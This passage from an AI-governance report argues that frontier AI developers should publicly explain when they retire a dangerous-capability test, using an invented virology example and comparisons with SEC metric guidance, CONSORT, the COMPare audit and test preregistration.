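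The nine fields cover three things that these proposals don't: an overlap run, a plan to rerun the old test, and what now supports the developer's safety conclusion. San Joaquin and colleagues' deprecation report has no entry for any of them. Neither GovAI's priorities nor the idea of a taxonomy specifically covers them, though *Defeater Cards* comes close on the last. Dropping a rule-out test removes part of the case for releasing a model, whereas San Joaquin and colleagues were writing about benchmarks in general, which can be dropped without affecting any release decision.

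### How an overlap run works

An overlap run, in which a model takes both tests, is most useful with two or more models, because readers can then see whether the tests rank the models in the same order and show similar gaps between them.

In the invented example, Model 5 scored 22% on the new protocol-planning task, and the developer had not run it on any earlier model. Suppose the task has 100 problems and the developer now runs it on Models 3 and 4.

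| Model | Old virology test | New protocol-planning task |
|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 88% | 9% |
| Model 4 | 90% | 22% |
| Model 5 | Not run | 22% |

Models 3 and 4 were two points apart on the old test, too close to distinguish with only 100 questions, but they are 13 points apart on the new task. By the formula from the first section, the standard error of that difference is √(0.09 × 0.91/100 + 0.22 × 0.78/100), or about 5 points, so the gap is more than 2.5 times the standard error. Model 4 was better at planning protocols, and the old test did not show the improvement. With only 50 problems, the same gap would have fallen just short of 95% confidence.

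The overlap run also shows that Model 5 did about as well as Model 4, although a test of this size could have missed a true difference of up to 11 points either way. Without that run, Model 5's 22% looked like a collapse from 90%, and a more careful reader might have suspected a hidden rise. The large gain came one release earlier, in Model 4, which people may have been using for months. If the developer chose Model 4's safeguards on the assumption that it was barely stronger than Model 3, it should review them.

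These runs cannot show how the old line relates to a new one, because both models scored far above 50% on the virology test. Model 2, which scored 46%, would be more useful. If it scored 2% on the new task and the developer set the new line at 40%, a model would need far more ability to reach the new line than the old one. The developer could still use the new line, but should present it as evidence about a more serious capability. The developer should not suggest that Model 5 has dropped below the level Model 3 passed.

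The comparison works only if the models take the new test under the same conditions. Suppose the developer gave Model 3 one attempt at each problem but gave Model 4 three, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with an 8% chance of success on each attempt would then score 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. Model 4 could get its 22% while being slightly worse than Model 3, and the apparent rise would come entirely from the extra attempts. (This assumes that all the problems are equally hard and the attempts independent. Real models tend to fail the same problems repeatedly, so extra attempts usually help less.)

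Web access, more computing time or a version of the model that doesn't refuse can distort the scores in the same way. Developers need to improve their elicitation, and a new test is a natural time to do it. They can keep results comparable by running at least one model under both the old and new conditions, as Anthropic did when it updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test.

Running the old and new tests on the same models takes only modest extra work when the tests are automated. San Joaquin and colleagues note that developers can apply a new benchmark immediately to models that took the old one, without retraining them. Studies with human participants are much harder to repeat, and the developer may need to recruit new people to study a model it no longer offers. In that case, the developer can reasonably skip the overlap run, state that there was none, and warn readers against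 comparing the scores.

If the old test was faulty, its scores are unreliable, and the developer should instead use the overlap run to recheck models it has already released. It should give the new test to every released model whose clearance depended on the old test, because those models may be more dangerous than it thought.

### Which reasons need which evidence

A claim that a test is saturated needs scores and some evidence of where the ceiling is. OpenAI supplied both for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It is not a dangerous capability evaluation, but OpenAI says that tracking this kind of progress is also part of its Preparedness Framework. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

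Because a score of 80.9% doesn't look saturated, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that. A similar audit of TroubleshootingBench, on which Astra scored at most about 63%, would show whether OpenAI is right that it may be approaching saturation.

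For a test of a dangerous capability, the developer also has to state the score below which it considers the capability ruled out, because models can pass that score long before they saturate the test.

If a test is dropped because it is flawed, the explanation should describe the flaw and its effect on past scores. In SWE-bench Verified, some automated checks rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. For example, in 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required details, such as a particular function name, that the problem description did not mention. But the models had also seen some of the problems or answers in training, which raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

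Readers therefore cannot correct the old results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A developer that withdraws a biology test can state which kind of fault it found without publishing any of the questions.

The same case shows that a replacement can have faults too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a substitute and disclosed that it had found some contamination there, though much less. The notice did not compare the same models' scores on both benchmarks. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After a further audit, it judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken and withdrew its recommendation. A developer that introduces a replacement should list the faults it already knows about, since readers may otherwise trust the new test more than the developer does.

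If the developer drops a test because a model has crossed the threshold, further scores matter less than the safeguards that follow. The explanation should name those safeguards, say when they took effect and cite evidence that they work. Such evidence is hard to provide. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve. A developer can at least publish its own safeguard tests and state what result would make it add protection.

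Readers also need to know how much the developer relied on the retired test, which may not be clear from its safety framework. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares several companies' biological thresholds, notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A reader of that policy cannot tell whether a missing test was decisive or one of many, so the developer has to say which when it drops the test.

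Some reasons for dropping a test need little evidence. A developer that skipped a test because a stronger model had already been tested should identify that model, link to its results and explain why the developer considers the new model less capable. If the results have only moved to a risk report, a link is enough.

### A complete explanation and a weak one

The developer in the invented example could cover all nine fields like this:

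> We have retired Virology Questions 1.2 (100 questions), which we used to judge whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Models 3 and 4 scored 88% and 90%, far above our 50% rule-out line. The answer key was wrong on seven of the ten questions Model 4 missed, so the test can hardly measure further progress. Protocol Planning 1.0 (100 problems) replaces it. Models 3, 4 and 5 scored 9%, 22% and 22%. Our rule-out line is 40%, just below the weakest of 12 trained biologists. We set it on 3 March, before testing any version of Model 5. Every model had one attempt per question, no web access and no refusal training. We assume that Model 5 has the knowledge the old test measured, and we keep the safeguards we adopted for Model 3. Our conclusion that Model 5 cannot plan the whole procedure rests on the new test and on red teaming by six virologists. The biology team proposed the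 change, and the chief risk officer approved it on 10 March. We will run the old test on each new flagship model and publish the score.

This explanation gives readers enough information to disagree with the developer. They could object that twelve biologists is a small group and that the weakest member may have had a bad day, which would make 40% an unreliable threshold. Nothing in the text would help anyone grow a virus. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement about it.

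A weak explanation of the same decision might read:

> Our virology benchmark is saturated, so we have replaced it with a more realistic protocol-planning evaluation. Model 5 scored 22%, which leaves considerable room for improvement. We still judge its biological risk acceptable.

Every sentence in it could be true, and it leaves out most of what a reader needs.

| Field | What the weak explanation provides |
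|---|---|
| Name and version | A description of the test, without its name or version |
| Harm scenario | Nothing |
| Last scores and elicitation | Nothing, so readers don't learn that Model 4 was 40 points above the line |
| Reason, with evidence | The word "saturated", without evidence |
| Replacement and its line | A description and a score, but no line |
| Overlap run | Nothing, so the jump from Model 3 to Model 4 stays hidden |
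| What now carries the conclusion | Nothing, so readers may assume that the 22% does |
| Who approved it, and when | Nothing |
| Plan to rerun the old test | Nothing |

The most misleading phrase is "room for improvement." It suits a product benchmark, where the developer wants a high score, and it can lead readers to treat 22% as low.

The developer could fix much of this problem by adding one sentence: "Models 3 and 4 scored 88% and 90% on the old test, against a rule-out line of 50%, so we assume that Model 5 also has this knowledge." It already has the scores, so it would not have to run any new tests.

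## Should the explanation be compulsory, and should it be public?

Developers should have to publish a few sentences of explanation whenever they retire a test that supported a safety conclusion, and give the sensitive details to a regulator. There are good reasons to keep a test's questions secret, but few to hide the fact that the test ended. Medicine's experience with a similar rule over many years suggests that people will often ignore it unless someone can check compliance and act on violations. Checking requires a dated record of the tests a developer planned to run, and such records barely exist in AI.

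### Three positions

Little of the debate is about retired tests, so the positions below come from wider arguments about how developers should report their evaluations.

Some would leave the matter to developers. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. But the company decides what to include, and it has not committed to publishing evaluation reports for the models it deploys. Reuel and colleagues also avoid compulsion. Their Evaluation Cards show readers which fields are blank but attach no grades or penalties.

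The voluntary approach has produced some good explanations, including OpenAI's section on retired evaluations, but it lets developers choose when to be open. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that they may be reluctant to share stress tests that reveal inadequate safeguards. In system cards, the fullest explanations likewise concerned tests with reassuring results. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, while the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of them.

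Others would require developers to report to an authority. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that developers give national governments safety information about each frontier model before releasing it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends reporting risks and decisions to regulators or internal review boards, and to red teamers and auditors. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation depends on developers stating the assumptions behind their evaluations. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy would also have them declare their judgement calls.

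Confidentiality can make developers more candid. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may be more willing to host an outside review if nobody publishes anything about it. But if the public learns only that a review took place, it cannot judge whether the developer fixed the problems. A notice that "the AI Office has received an explanation" would have the same defect.

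People who argue for publication want outsiders to be able to check safety claims. McCaslin and colleagues consider public transparency about dangerous capability tests, including how the results inform decisions, crucial for building trust. Carro, Burnell and colleagues complain in *PREP-Eval* that recent system cards contain very little about why developers chose some tests and left out others. Two of that paper's ten authors work at the AI Office. Both groups propose standards that developers could adopt voluntarily, so they support publication more clearly than compulsion.

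Publication has a practical advantage over confidential reporting because the AI Office has few staff and outsiders have done much of the work of comparing system cards.

### What can be public and what should stay confidential

The most serious objection to publication is that details could help attackers, or let developers train models to do well on the test. That risk depends on which details are published. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. The tiers don't mention retired tests, but they are easy to adapt.

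| Information about a retired test | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| That the test ended, when, and what kind of harm it concerned | Everyone |
| The reason, in general terms | Everyone, unless it exposes a weakness that the developer has not fixed |
| The last scores and the rule-out line | Everyone, in most cases |
| The full harm scenario and detailed methods | Regulators and trusted experts |
| The questions and answers, and specific weaknesses in a model | The developer, its evaluators and authorities that need them |

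The scores are the hardest item to classify as public or confidential. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when a model crosses a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. A developer could use this to withhold the result that ended a rule-out test. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's scores on biology tests that the model had passed, which suggests that such caution is usually unnecessary. An attacker can learn from a score of 90% that the model is capable, but the developer already reveals that when it announces stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. That would cover a developer that retires one rule-out test and relies on another.

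Training a model to the test requires the questions or something close to them, and a retirement notice can leave out both. The replacement test needs more protection than the old one because the developer's safety conclusion now depends on it.

Developers could still overuse secrecy. Regulators could borrow a remedy that *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes for research papers. Researchers would justify their redactions in public, and a confidential panel would check whether the hidden material was sensitive enough to withhold. Claims in the most restricted tier could not be the basis for stating that a model is below a threshold.

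### Changed metrics in company reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has dealt with a similar problem among listed companies, which often report measures of their own choosing, such as daily active users or same-store sales. A company could make its performance look better by changing how it calculates one of these measures. The SEC addressed this in *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020), which was published in the Federal Register and took effect on 25 February 2020.

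The SEC generally expects a company to define each metric, explain why it is useful to investors and describe how management uses it. A company that changes how it calculates or presents a metric should consider disclosing four things, as far as they are material:

- how the new method differs from the old one
- the reasons for the change
- its effects on the current figures and on those already reported
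- any other differences that matter for understanding the company's performance or prospects

If the change is significant, the company should also consider recalculating its earlier figures with the new method. Suppose a retailer used to count shops in same-store sales after 12 months and now waits 24. Recalculated figures would show whether sales had really grown, much as an overlap run shows whether a model has changed.

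The guidance is less strict than this list may suggest. A company need only "consider" disclosure, and information is material only if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The SEC also didn't expressly cover metrics that a company stops reporting altogether, but it did say that published metrics should not differ materially from those that management uses to run the business. This makes it awkward for a company to hide a figure that its executives still rely on. A similar principle for AI would cover a developer that stops publishing a test's results but still runs the test to guide its decisions.

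SEC staff can follow up on this guidance by writing to companies. In an exchange reproduced by the legal publisher JD Supra, they noted that News Corporation discussed performance indicators on its earnings calls. They asked the company to consider including measures such as broadcast subscribers in its formal report, with figures for earlier periods, or to explain why this was unnecessary. News Corporation agreed to revise future filings. The AI Office could send a developer a similar letter about a missing virology test.

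### Changed outcomes in clinical trials

Medicine has a more direct rule. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, the measures by which they will judge the treatment. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and publish only the three that looked best. The *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, added a requirement that researchers report any change to these outcomes made after the trial began, with reasons. Earlier studies had found that researchers often ignored their planned outcomes and published others.

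The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), keeps this duty for important changes. Hopewell and colleagues also ask researchers to give the trial's registration number and state where readers can find its protocol, the detailed plan for the trial. They cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They caution that this doesn't prove CONSORT caused the difference, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it.

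Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how well leading journals followed the rule in *COMPare*. They examined all 67 trials published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five journals listed as endorsing CONSORT. For each trial, they compared the published outcomes with those planned in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, in a registry entry. A second researcher checked each assessment, and a senior colleague then repeated it. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers had openly declared the change. When the team found undeclared discrepancies, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

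It had to send letters about 58 of the 67 trials. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes, the ones that matter most, and 55% of their secondary outcomes. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without declaring them. Researchers declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
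|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Printed letters after an average of 150 days and left the replies to the trials' authors |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Called the letters repetitive and too vague |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Published the letters online, but warned readers against relying on COMPare |
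| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Published the letters online and formally corrected one trial |

*JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although the trial reports they published included many unplanned ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* added that readers could compare the documents for themselves, but COMPare's trained team needed one to seven hours per trial to do that.

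Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the researchers' reactions in a second paper. Twenty teams replied to the 23 published letters, and nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers argued that others should trust them, or that the discrepancies didn't affect the main result.

The COMPare team was a party to these disputes, so its account is not neutral. But it published its coding sheets for anyone to check, and it knows of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it identified. Its study covered six weeks at five journals more than a decade ago, and reporting may have improved since.

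The journals had publicly endorsed a rule on changed measures, but most of the trials they published still broke it. Goldacre and colleagues suggest that CONSORT might distinguish journals that "endorse" the guidelines from those that "enforce" them. AI regulators relying on voluntary standards would need a similar distinction for developers that promise to explain retired tests.

Checking should be more manageable in AI because there are far fewer developers than medical researchers. If 15 companies each released four major models a year and each comparison took 20 hours, the work would take 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

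The comparison with medicine fails because most AI test suites are not in any register. COMPare could identify a missing outcome because the trial researchers had filed their plans. An outsider can compare an AI system card only with earlier cards, which can show that a test is gone but not whether the developer had planned to run it.

### Would a duty to explain make testing worse?

Paperwork could slow the replacement of weak tests. This would be a serious problem if developers needed permission first, because a flawed test might stay in use while they waited. A duty to explain would let a developer switch tests without permission on the day it found a fault and publish its reasons with the next release. Writing up the reasons need not take long, and the rule could excuse an overlap run of the old and new tests where one would be impractical.

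Some developers might keep a useless test to avoid explaining its removal. This is plausible for automated question sets, which cost little to run. Keeping a saturated test does limited harm, since readers can still see from its high scores that the danger is not ruled out. Keeping a faulty test that makes models look weak is much worse. Regulators could reduce the temptation by requiring an explanation whenever a developer stops relying on a test, even if it continues to publish the scores. The EU Code's requirement to use state-of-the-art tests also discourages signatories from keeping bad ones.

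Preventing explanations from becoming standard phrases is harder. COMPare did not assess the quality of researchers' reasons for changing an outcome, so a trial could have passed its check with a vague sentence. "Retired due to saturation" could become the equivalent in AI. Requiring the last score, the rule-out line and the date of the decision would help, because a developer can't copy those from its previous notice. A regulator can also ask follow-up questions, as the SEC's staff did. Even from an uninformative notice, readers would learn that the test had ended, which they might otherwise miss in a card of more than 300 pages.

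A fixed list of compulsory tests would indeed freeze a young science, but developers can explain changes without one. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a similar objection to COMPare, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They were right that an early plan can be wrong, but CONSORT allows researchers to change their plans, and COMPare objected only when researchers didn't disclose the changes. COMPare added two outcomes after its own study began and reported them as additions in its paper.

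### Would registering tests in advance make the rule enforceable?

A developer would register a test suite by filing a dated list of the tests it intends to run, with their rule-out lines, before seeing the results. Carro and colleagues propose a version of this for AI evaluations in general. They stress that the registered plan is "not carved in stone", but evaluators would document and justify any departure from it.

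The technical side is fairly easy. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its full specification before data collection, using software that records every later edit. But the practice is rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to an advance registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their database. Their voluntary status label was also blank for every benchmark, though some may well have been retired.

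Developers can register a test without revealing it. A project seeking money on the funding site Manifund does this with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. A developer could now publish the hash of a file containing its virology questions and rule-out line, and later show the file to a regulator, who could confirm that nothing had changed. The project's founder, who has an interest in promoting the idea, admits that adoption is close to zero. The founder also says that an assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing.

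A hash proves only that a file existed by a certain date. A developer could register ten plans and later reveal only the one that suited it. To prevent this, the register would have to number each developer's entries and require the developer to account for all of them.

Timing is another difficulty. Registration works in medicine because the data don't exist when researchers file their plans. An AI developer can test early versions of a model, see the scores and then register only the tests it likes. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied a related problem, in which researchers adjust the instructions they give a model until it produces the result they want. They propose registering the method and then using the first suitable model released afterwards. In two experiments covering 20 models, this would have blocked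 73.9% and 72.7% of the manipulated results. The rate was lower, but still at least 50%, when all the models came from one company.

The principle also applies to dangerous capability evaluations, although those percentages don't carry over directly. A developer should register its tests before training produces a version of the model it can run them on. If it registers later, it should disclose which tests it has already run.

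Even with perfect timing, registering a separate plan for each model would catch a test dropped between the plan and the release, but not one dropped between models. Each clinical trial has its own outcomes, whereas a developer's tests continue from one model to the next. Suppose the developer in the invented example registers a plan for Model 5 that contains only the protocol-planning task, then runs that task and reports the score. The card matches the plan, so a check like COMPare's would find nothing wrong, even though the developer has dropped the virology test.

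A standing register would close this gap. Each test would stay on it until the developer closed the entry and gave a reason. Anyone could then compare the register with a new system card and find tests that had disappeared without explanation. METR's template for companies whose models are still behind the frontier comes close to this. A company using it would express its thresholds as scores, publish changes when it adopts them and keep a changelog with links to earlier versions. The register would have to name specific tests, or it would have the same loophole as a vaguely worded framework.

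A register makes violations visible, but someone still has to act on them. US law requires clinical trials to be registered, but COMPare still found widespread misreporting. Goldacre and colleagues credit much of the growth in registration to a committee of medical editors, whose member journals announced in 2005 that they would not consider unregistered trials. A regulator could similarly refuse to accept a low score as rule-out evidence unless the developer had registered the test in advance and explained what happened to the test it replaced.
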